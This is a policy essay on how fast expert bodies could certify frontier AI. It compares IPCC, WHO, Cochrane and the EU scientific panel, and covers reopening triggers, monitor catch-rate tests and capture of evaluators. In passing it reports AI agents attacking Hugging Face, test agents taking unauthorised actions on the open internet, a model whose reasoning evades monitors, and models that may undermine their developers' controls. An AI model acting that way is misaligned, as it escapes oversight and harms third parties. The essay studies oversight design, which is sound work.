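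The August search finds nothing, so an editor changes only the search date. In September OpenAI reports, as it did in reality, that monitors are substantially worse at following GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than earlier models' reasoning. The rule applies, and two panel members examine the evidence. Most of it comes from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. The result concerns a new kind of model, so the panel can't average it with older results as a medical reviewer would. The members instead split the finding in two.

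| Version | Last search | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 July 2026 | Monitoring written reasoning detects most rule-breaking by leading models | Medium |
| 1.0 | 1 August 2026 | No change | Medium |
| 2.0 (draft) | 10 September 2026 | Monitoring detects most rule-breaking by models that reason in readable text | Medium |
| 2.0 (draft) | 10 September 2026 | Monitoring is less reliable for GPT-6 Astra and may be for models of similar design | Low |

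Two people could write the draft in a week or two, but it would then need approval, and that could easily stall. OpenAI could fairly argue that tests with instructed evasion are weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. A rival planning a similar design would object to the words "models of similar design", while a developer with a conventional model might want stronger wording.

If governments had to approve the new wording line by line, as they do for IPCC summaries, it would wait until their next meeting. The IPCC's sessions in Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa were five and seven months apart. A draft from September 2026 might have reached the October session, but a draft from April would have waited six months. Monthly searches would be of little use, because the published text could change only about twice a year.

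WHO avoids this by approving the procedure beforehand. A review committee approved the plan for the COVID-19 guideline, a standing steering committee decides when to reassess a drug, and the expert panel makes the recommendation. Governments could do the same for AI by agreeing once on the rule for revisions and leaving each revision to the experts. They would find this much harder to accept if the findings determined whether a system got a permit, because they could not adapt the findings the way health systems can adapt WHO's advice.

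The panel could at least warn readers while it debated new wording. In 2016 Cochrane designed labels to show whether a review was up to date or had an update pending, but never introduced them. An AI panel could mark its July finding "under review" on the day OpenAI's report came out, since the label wouldn't commit it to any new wording. But if the label also suspended a permit, whoever applied it could stop a company's work until the new wording was approved.

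## Standing technical committees and certificates that can be reopened

Governments could let a standing technical committee suspend and restore permits. Such a committee is a permanent expert body that can examine a question and report at any time without a new mandate. It would have to suspend a permit within days, and examine the evidence properly before restoring it.

A standing technical committee is fast for four reasons. It already has members, whereas the IPCC spent five months choosing authors for the Working Group I report. It already has a mandate, whereas planning for that report began 19 months into AR6. Its experts can examine the systems themselves instead of waiting for a company or a journal to publish. And it has to answer by a set date. Each body now doing this kind of work on AI lacks at least one of these advantages.

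### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act comes closest to a standing committee with legal force. The European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (1 June 2026) that it had appointed 60 experts for two-year terms, most of whom work at universities. According to the Commission's page on the panel, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and Bengio is also a member.

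The panel's main power is to send a qualified alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act on general-purpose models. An alert is a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. More than half the members, at least 31 of the 60, must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, for example by demanding documents, evaluating the model or ordering the provider to reduce the risk. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

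Two weeks is very quick for a regulator, but the period starts only when the AI Office has a complete alert, and the office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. The regulation sets no deadline for the panel's own work. Panel members can't demand anything from a company directly, so the member in charge of a task needs the support of 20 people, a third of the panel, to ask the AI Office to request information. The office then has another two weeks to agree or refuse. An alert that relied on a company's internal documents would therefore probably take more than a month, plus the time the company took to reply.

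The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who start an alert on their own initiative work unpaid. Most of Cochrane's living reviews of COVID-19 research lapsed, partly because their authors had to fit them around other jobs, and the same could happen here.

The voting rule would also be a poor fit for a body that could suspend permits. An alarm needs 31 votes, so it fails if 30 members are unconvinced or don't reply. A certifier worried mainly about missing a danger would let a minority suspend a permit but require a majority to restore it.

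The panel has hardly had time to prove itself. The Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models and fine them on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. By then OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models, twelve weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Commission's page on the panel, which it last updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert. (The panel could have sent one privately, since alerts are not among the documents that the Commission has to publish.)

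Setting up the panel also took a long time. The Commission adopted the rules in March 2025 and invited applications that June, in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), but announced the members almost a year later. A standing committee has to be set up only once, though its members' terms need renewing. A government that waited for an emergency to set one up would get no help from it during that emergency.

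### How quickly investigators have reported

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has reported fastest. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking skills. They found that some of the AI agents under test had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet since 25 July, and they stopped every run within an hour. Cyber Daily dates AISI's *Incident Report* to 4 August, a week later.

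AISI could move this quickly because it was investigating its own test on its own computers. Its staff had the records of all 122 runs and didn't need permission to read them. But its monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran, so the activity lasted up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI also concedes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

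Outsiders investigating a company take longer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack, which ended on 13 July. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, but spent only six of those days on OpenAI's premises. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they had planned to spend two days there but found gaps in the data, and OpenAI didn't supply a more complete set of transcripts until their third and last visit.

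METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about models the company had on 15 July, using confidential information from Anthropic. It published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

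| Body | Access | Subject | Days until it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Its own test systems | Agents' behaviour detected on 28 July | 7 |
| METR and Redwood | Six days at OpenAI | Attack that ended on 13 July | 44 |
| METR | Confidential data from Anthropic | Models as of 15 July | 113 |

The 113 days are not strictly comparable, because METR was checking a long argument about risk rather than reconstructing an event, and Anthropic did not publish its own report until August. Still, all three reported within four months, while the IPCC's fastest recent special report took 34 months from the request. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the models in METR's review of Anthropic were almost one doubling behind the frontier when the review appeared. A committee could work at this speed if it suspended permits first and investigated afterwards.

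### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators could watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, instead of receiving a finished model to test.

Anthropic named its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, within a week. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

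Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-person team has company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design.

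METR is the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission.

OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, nine weeks after its chief executive's promise. It chose four organisations, whose terms vary widely.

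- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's.
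- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Researchers who spoke to NPR agreed, and one said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

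The limit on what Transluce may publish would matter most to a certifier. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may publish results only about released models. Their full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public, and any certifier relying on public reports, would learn about the older models but not the newest.

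Embedded evaluators have the access that the EU panel lacks, but they have no legal power. If METR found something alarming at Anthropic, it could publish the finding, but Anthropic could carry on. A legislator who wanted a fast certifier would have to combine access with legal power, either by placing the panel's experts inside each company or by requiring embedded evaluators to report to the panel.

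### Technical bodies under treaties

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has had a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel for more than three decades. The panel publishes a progress report every year, usually in time for governments' summer talks, and a full assessment about every four years. When governments ask it a question at their autumn meeting, it usually answers before the next one. An AI panel on this schedule would be no faster than the International AI Safety Report.

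The treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted to halt the race to superintelligence would set up a permanent technical body. Member governments would oversee it through a council, and expert staff would track AI chips and check training runs. The body could adjust technical limits, such as the cap of 10^24 computing operations on a training run, without governments having to renegotiate the whole treaty.

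To hold capability steady against the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues assume, the body would have to cut the computing cap by about 9% every month. At Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, the monthly cut would be about 17%. If the body left the cap unchanged until the treaty's first three-yearly review, then even at the slower rate developers could by then reach capabilities that had needed 27 times the permitted computing when the treaty began.

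Governments that opposed a cut could delay it, and each month of delay would loosen the limit in practice. The treaty could avoid this by setting in advance a schedule of cuts that would continue unless the council voted to stop them.

### What makes a certificate lapse

Without an expiry date, even a fast committee's certificate would stay in force after the evidence behind it was outdated. The committee can guard against this by setting the certificate's scope and how long it is valid, and by naming the events that force a review before it expires (reopening triggers).

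A certificate for one fixed version of a model goes out of date slowly, but companies soon replace the model. If a committee had taken two months to certify GPT-6 Astra, the certificate would have covered OpenAI's leading model for about two weeks.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical software that its makers keep retraining. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the intended changes, sets a test and a pass mark for each, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, software that looks for tumours in scans could learn from new scans as long as it still found at least the agreed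 share of tumours in a test set the manufacturer had kept aside.

An AI committee could use this approach for routine updates, such as changes to a model's writing style. It would work less well for a new frontier model, which may gain abilities that nobody planned. For instance, Astra's looped design made its written reasoning harder to monitor, which a plan written for earlier models would probably not have anticipated. A change outside the plan would need a new certificate.

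A certificate can also cover a whole class of systems, as a decision to lift a ban on superintelligence would. Such a certificate goes out of date as fast as the frontier advances. Suppose the time horizon doubles every D months, and the committee tolerates k doublings between its literature cut-off and the certificate's last day. If the committee issues the certificate L months after the cut-off, it can be valid for at most kD − L months. This table assumes L is two months.

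| Doublings tolerated | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 5 months | 22 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months | 46 months |
| 3 | 10 months | 19 months | 70 months |

A 12-month certificate therefore spans 3.5 doublings at the four-month rate. A cautious committee would issue certificates for six months at most, unless progress slowed.

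**Reopening triggers.** Engineers who build dangerous systems often write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must review the whole case at least every five years, and the regulator must accept any significant change before the operator makes it.

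A safety case also shows which events should reopen it, because it breaks the overall claim into smaller ones that evidence can refute. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will examine four such claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If any of these were false, the overall claim that the model is under control would be much weaker. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building all such assessments around verifying or refuting a developer's claims. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, also attaches measurements to a safety case's claims, so that a bad reading shows which part of the argument has failed.

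The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which most leading developers have signed, already has rules for reopening a safety assessment. A developer must give the AI Office a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. If it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for instance because of a serious incident or a new capability, it must update the report. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that have not changed. But the developer itself writes the report and decides whether the explanation still holds, and the model stays on sale in the meantime.

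Triggers based on incidents only work if somebody records the incidents. METR has asked companies to log them systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder. The committee would also need to grade incidents by seriousness, because the reviews might never end if every incident reopened a certificate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at the company that showed a loss of control.

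Each added trigger also makes a false alarm more likely. If a certificate had five triggers and each had a 1% chance of going off wrongly in any month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. With two triggers it would be about 21%. A committee could tolerate some false alarms if reviews were quick and suspensions were short.

When an event triggers a review, the law can either leave the permit in force while the committee investigates or suspend it first. A developer that keeps its permit has a reason to prolong the investigation. Suspension would encourage it to hand over its data quickly, an incentive OpenAI apparently lacked when METR and Redwood came to investigate. But a harmless model may then be out of use for some weeks.

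### A certificate suspended in its fifth month

Suppose a standing committee of 15 experts certifies on 1 January that a company may train and run a new class of models, using evidence up to the previous 1 November. The certificate expires on 31 December. It depends on AI monitors that read the models' written reasoning, and every month an outside tester plants examples of rule-breaking to see how many the monitors catch. By law, a catch rate below 95% suspends the certificate.

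On 12 May, in the fifth month, the monitors catch only 88%.

| Day | Date | Step | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 May | The tester records the 88% result | In force |
| 5 | 17 May | Last day for the tester and the company to report it | In force |
| 7 | 19 May | Two duty members confirm that the test was valid and the result below 95% | Suspended |
| 14 | 26 May | The company hands over its data and its explanation | Suspended |
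| 42 | 23 June | Three members without ties to the company report on the cause | Suspended |
| 49 | 30 June | The committee votes | Restored, narrowed or withdrawn |
| 60 | 11 July | Deadline if the committee has not voted | Lapses |

The duty members only check a number against a limit the committee set beforehand, which two people can do in two days. They don't have to decide on day 7 whether the models are dangerous. During the suspension the company may not train new models in this class or offer them to new customers. Existing customers could keep using models already on sale, with people checking the riskier tasks, since withdrawing the models at once could also cause harm.

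By 23 June the three investigators have found the cause. A routine update in April shortened the models' written reasoning, and the monitors had been trained on longer reasoning. The company reverses the update and asks for a new test. The committee allows only one retest, to limit the chance of a lucky pass, and uses planted examples that the company hasn't seen. The monitors catch 97% of them. On 30 June, 11 of the 15 members vote to restore the certificate, one more than the two-thirds majority the law requires. They also require a test before the company releases any update that shortens the reasoning.

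If the monitors had failed again, the committee could have withdrawn the certificate or narrowed it to the models trained before April. If members had deadlocked, the certificate would have lapsed on 11 July, so nobody could have kept the permit in force by stalling.

The restored certificate still expires on 31 December. The company applies for renewal in September, with new evidence that the committee can use up to 1 November. If the committee is late, the certificate lapses anyway, although a fair law might allow one 30-day extension if the company is not to blame.

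The suspension came 199 days after the original evidence cut-off. If the time horizon doubled every four months, models could by then handle tasks about three times as long as at the cut-off. Without a trigger, the permit would have stayed in force until they could handle tasks eleven times as long. Even with the trigger, people may have relied on failing monitors for up to 37 days, because the failure could have begun just after the April test. Weekly tests would have cut that maximum to two weeks.

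### Access, capture and legitimacy

Evaluators have so far depended on companies for access, and companies have used this to influence what evaluators publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its write-up. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this does not describe all its talks, and OpenAI says it does not seek to approve whole reports. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face, but said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders back had affected how they wrote and redacted the report.

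A law that required certificates would reverse much of this dependence, because a company that refused access would get no certificate. Refusing access later could trigger the reopening of a certificate. This works only where the committee's government can stop the company from operating. The EU could keep a model off the European market, but it couldn't stop an American company from training one.

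Capture is harder to prevent, because few people outside the companies understand frontier models well enough to judge them. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. An open letter from evaluators argues against such commercial ties. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The nonprofits also have ties to regulators. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, both sit on the EU's scientific panel, and their organisations have agreements to assess OpenAI. This does not necessarily breach the panel's rules, which forbid contracts with providers that could affect a member's independence, and the Commission publishes members'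 declarations of interest. But their position would be awkward if the panel had to vote on an alert about OpenAI.

Governments could pay evaluators from a levy on developers, so that no company chose or funded its own examiner. They could also exclude members from cases where they have ties, as the example does, and make them wait before taking jobs at the companies they judged. Because there are few experts, each rule would leave fewer people to do the work. Training and employing testers, as the UK's AISI does, might partly solve this problem, though AISI too needs developers to give it models with their safety filters turned off.

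The small size of these teams is also a problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's team to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, and Krell answered that banks get whole teams of inspectors and have decades of established procedure. He is probably right that six people would miss things if they tried to review everything. A certifier doesn't have to review everything, because the company has to prove its claims and the committee can concentrate on the few that the certificate depends on. But a committee that had to certify each new model from five or six companies would still need far more than 15 members, or a large staff.

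For supporters of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the most serious objection to a committee is that its verdict is not the "broad scientific consensus" they asked for. Under the EU's voting rule, 31 people could decide the verdict. No government would have approved the text, so ministers could dismiss it more easily than an IPCC summary.

A two-part system could solve some of these problems. A large panel, with governments involved, would take as long as it needed to agree on a safety standard, including the triggers, and the standing committee's only job would be to apply it to particular systems. The standard would have broad consensus behind it, and the committee could act quickly enough to keep certificates current. But between editions of the standard, the committee would have to replace tests that no longer worked, which would change what the panel had agreed.

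The committee could also have more freedom to suspend a permit than to grant one. Two members could suspend a permit, as in the example, while lifting the ban in the first place would need the large panel. The committee can correct a mistaken suspension after a delay of some weeks, but it might never be able to correct a mistaken decision to let someone build a superintelligence.

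## What faster assessments give up

A standing committee can suspend a permit within days, but governments don't have to endorse what it writes. They don't have to endorse interim updates or rolling assessments either. This table compares all three with the two IPCC formats, using real examples.

| Format | Months from mandate to publication | Age of evidence | Authors and reviewers | Who approves the text | Can it change a legal status? |
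|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IPCC cycle (AR6) | 89, or 70 to the first report | 6 months at publication, 87 when replaced (Working Group I) | 234 authors and editors; 1,237 experts and 42 governments reviewed the second draft (Working Group I) | Governments, line by line | No |
| Special report (1.5°C) | 34 | 5 months at publication; when replaced, 29 if work on the next report starts from an approved outline at publication, or 39 if governments only request it then | About 100 authors (104 for the ocean report) | Governments, line by line | No |
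| Yearly report with updates (International AI Safety Report) | 14 | 2 months at publication, 14 when replaced, or 10 with an update | Over 100 experts and dozens of reviewers; 14 to 19 writers and 3 to 5 outside readers per update | The chair and writers | No |
| Rolling assessment (WHO, Cochrane) | About 1 for WHO's remdesivir advice | Typically 5 months at publication, 18 when replaced (Cochrane) | An expert panel or author team | The panel or the editors | Not by itself |
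| Standing committee (EU scientific panel) | Up to 4, judging by AISI's and METR's investigations | 2 months at issue, 14 at the end of a one-year certificate | 60 members | A majority of members | Yes, if a law says so; the EU panel can only send alerts |

The times are not strictly comparable. The IPCC's run from the start of the cycle or the request for a report, WHO's from the release of trial results, and the investigators' from an incident or the date of the models they examined.

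The last column depends more on legislation than on format, since a parliament could make a permit depend on any of these texts, including an IPCC report.

### What government approval is worth

When a government approves an IPCC summary, others can later quote the text back to it, though the approval creates no legal duty to act.

In the Netherlands, the citizens' group Urgenda sued the state for doing too little about climate change. The case summary *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands* lists findings from AR4 and AR5 that the courts relied on and the state did not dispute, including that 2°C of warming risks dangerous and irreversible change. The judges could therefore focus on what the state owed its citizens. They ordered it to cut emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

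The 25% came from a chapter of AR4's Working Group III report, and delegates had not negotiated that chapter line by line. But governments had spent years using its range of 25% to 40% for rich countries in UN climate talks, and the Supreme Court gave weight to that. So line-by-line approval can't be the only reason IPCC findings carry authority.

The International Court of Justice has also relied on the IPCC. Its advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), calls the IPCC's reports "the best available science" on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* (2025) reports that the judges met privately with Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, and eight other climate scientists in November 2024. The court adopted the opinion unanimously and treated 1.5°C as the primary agreed temperature goal, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's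 *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). A University of Auckland commentary, *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, finds the science "thoroughly interwoven" with the court's analysis of states' duty to prevent environmental harm.

*Three Highest Courts, One Message* (2026), by the environmental law institute IGSD, compares the International Court of Justice's climate opinion with those of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. All three opinions rely mainly on the IPCC in finding that "deep, rapid, and sustained" emission cuts are necessary. The opinions are advisory, so they don't bind governments as a judgment against them would.

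The International Court of Justice cited AR6's synthesis report 28 months after its publication, and the science was still sound. If the time horizon of frontier AI systems doubled every four months, a court relying on an AI report of the same age would be seven doublings behind.

Governments that have approved an IPCC summary don't have to argue about its numbers again in climate negotiations. When they concluded the first global stocktake in Dubai in 2023, they copied AR6's estimate that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting emissions 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035 from 2019 levels.

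Governments may still refuse to welcome a report after approving its summary. At the UN climate talks in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the 1.5°C report, whose summary governments had approved by consensus two months earlier. The United States had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Governments still drew on the report in 2021, when they put one of its main figures, a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 from the 2010 level, into the Glasgow Climate Pact.

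A government can also stop taking part. President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC in January 2026, after it had already missed the sessions in Hangzhou and Lima. Fifty-five authors from US institutions are still working on the AR7 reports, but Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* (2026) notes that, as things stand, the US government will have no say in their wording. A future litigant could therefore quote AR6, but not AR7, against the US government as a text it had approved.

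### Who stands behind the AI reports

The United States also declined to endorse the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026, although the first had carried the Commerce Department's name. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general. The United States had not abandoned all such agreements, since that month it joined more than 80 countries in signing a declaration on AI in New Delhi, which MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) describes as emphasising innovation and voluntary safeguards.

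The refusal did less harm to the report than it would have done to an IPCC summary. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the United Kingdom, China and the EU, backed the report and nominated people to give technical feedback, but they didn't approve its text. Bengio and colleagues also note that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy. Any of those governments could therefore disown a finding without contradicting itself.

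The report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has even less government backing. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel says the text represents neither the UN's views nor any government's. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably a mistake for "unanimous"), and none of them has to endorse every point.

That wording is honest, and it probably helped 40 people from different countries finish a report four months after they first met. The same wording would be of little use to a certifier, because a company that lost its permit could ask which members had disagreed and about what. A certifying panel would need to record its votes on each finding.

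The panel's report still reached governments quickly. It informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva that July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). This shows that a report can inform diplomacy without diplomats' approval, though nobody has yet tried to hold a government to this one.

### An error that slow review missed

The slow stages are also supposed to catch mistakes. The 2007 Working Group II report of the IPCC's fourth assessment (AR4) stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The next sentence predicted that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The two predictions contradict each other, and the glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres.

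*Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) traced the wording of the IPCC's 2035 claim to a 1999 article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. A Russian glaciologist, V.M. Kotlyakov, had predicted that the total area of glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The magazine changed 2350 to 2035 and applied the figure to the Himalaya. The IPCC chapter instead cited a report by the conservation group WWF, but that report doesn't contain the area figures.

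An arithmetic mistake reveals the copying. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year. The magazine divided by 21 instead of 121 and got 135, which also appears in the IPCC's table. The WWF report has the right figure. Banerjee and Collins suspect that one author pasted in the magazine's text and another added the WWF reference when a reviewer asked for more sources, but they call this speculation.

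The chapter on Asia drew more than 1,500 review comments. *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reconstructed how the comments on glaciers were handled. Six experts read the glacier section in the first draft without criticising it. David Saltz, an ecologist, pointed out a contradiction in the second draft, and the chapter's authors replied that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler, a climate scientist at Newcastle University, suggested papers showing that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, but the authors replied that they couldn't get hold of the papers. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and a lead author for Working Group I, says he warned the IPCC about the paragraph in 2006, before publication.

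Government review may have worked better. India objected that the glacier claim in the draft summary for policymakers was "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should be deleted. The authors removed it, though they were also shortening the text. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, noted that the claim never reached the final summary or the synthesis report. But governments approve only the summaries line by line, and the claim stayed in the full 938-page report.

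The claim was in print for nearly three years. Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, was among the first to investigate it, and in November 2009 Kaser scanned the unpublished study that the magazine claimed to quote. The study contained no such prediction. In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) conceded that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

The UN and the IPCC then commissioned the InterAcademy Council's review. Several of its recommendations bear directly on the glacier error:

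- Review editors should use their authority to make authors deal with serious comments, and should summarise the most important issues for them.
- Authors should answer those issues in detail, the other substantive comments briefly, and editorial ones not at all.
- The IPCC should enforce its rules on sources that have not been through peer review, and flag them in the text.
- A small executive committee should act between plenary sessions, for example by approving minor corrections.

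In 2011 the IPCC set up an executive committee and a procedure for correcting errors, but it did not adopt the shorter replies, and in AR6 authors still had to answer every comment in writing. The InterAcademy Council had warned that authors on a tight schedule might not consider comments carefully. Although the cycle as a whole was slow, the authors revised their chapters in a hurry, so a longer cycle would not necessarily have prevented the error.

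### A rapid synthesis that had to be withdrawn

Fast work has failed in a similar way. In July 2021 a team led by Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, published a pooled analysis of trials of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, against COVID-19. Many of the trials had not been peer-reviewed. The analysis suggested that the drug cut deaths by about half. Within days, a website withdrew one of the most influential trials, from Egypt, after a medical student in London found copied text and implausible patient data. The journal later retracted the analysis, and when Hill's team left out the suspect trials, the survival benefit was no longer statistically significant.

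Hill's team and the IPCC's authors both trusted a source they had not examined closely enough. The ivermectin analysis did more immediate harm, because people were already taking the drug instead of proven treatments. But outsiders exposed its main weakness within weeks of publication, while the glacier claim stood for 33 months. (WHO's reversal on remdesivir was different, because new trials had changed the estimate.)

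A fast panel could make more mistakes than a slow one and still mislead people less. Suppose a slow panel gets one finding in 100 badly wrong and corrects it after 33 months, while a fast panel gets three wrong and corrects each after three months. For every 100 findings, readers would face 33 months of error from the slow panel and nine from the fast one. These error rates are invented, and the fast panel only does better if somebody keeps checking its work. Nobody was doing that for most of the lapsed Cochrane reviews.

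This reasoning applies only to decisions that people can undo. For a decision to allow superintelligence, being right the first time matters far more than correcting errors quickly.

### Whether authority takes time

One view is that people accept a finding because they helped to produce it. According to the InterAcademy Council, line-by-line approval is meant to make governments more likely to "buy in" to the conclusions. Andrew Gage, a Canadian environmental lawyer, told Scientific American that fossil fuel companies rarely challenge IPCC findings in court because their scientists have input into the review. He said it is harder for any of the players to disagree "when they were involved". On this view, a committee that decides in seven weeks can't have that effect, because the losing side will say it wasn't consulted.

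The opposing view is that authority comes from independent experts who show their evidence and methods, and that such experts can work quickly. The InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC is a good example. Its 12-member committee took four months, held public sessions, heard from more than 400 people and had 12 outside experts review the draft. Governments did not approve its text, yet the IPCC adopted some of its main recommendations. The IPCC's openness also helped the committee find out what had gone wrong, since the IPCC had published every review comment and the authors' replies.

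But the council was advising an organisation that had asked for help and badly needed to recover public trust. A company that had just lost a permit worth billions would be much less receptive. Oweke (2026) argues in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN panel must balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy, which suggests that neither view is enough on its own.

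Participation also takes less time than its defenders suggest. The steps that gave governments ownership of the Working Group I report took only 12 of its 70 months. The council thought the IPCC could shorten the final session by requiring written comments beforehand and approving the summary by section instead of line by line. It also reported that these sessions commonly end in all-night meetings, which favour big delegations and people with stamina, so a session's length is a poor measure of how fairly governments took part. However, the need for consensus can prolong participation indefinitely, as the dispute over AR7's timetable shows.

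Which view is right probably depends on who has to accept the finding. Independent experts with open methods can persuade a court or the public. A government that stands to lose from a finding is harder to persuade, and its earlier agreement is useful mainly because others can hold the government to it.

### Slow criteria and fast decisions

The two-part system, in which a slow intergovernmental panel sets the criteria and a standing committee applies them, is meant to have both kinds of authority. In aviation, governments similarly agree on international safety standards, and national authorities certify each aircraft type.

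Governments would approve the criteria before anyone knew which company would fail them. It is easier to agree that monitors must catch 95% of planted rule-breaking than to agree that 88% is too low after a rival's model has scored it. The committee's verdicts would also rest on recent evidence.

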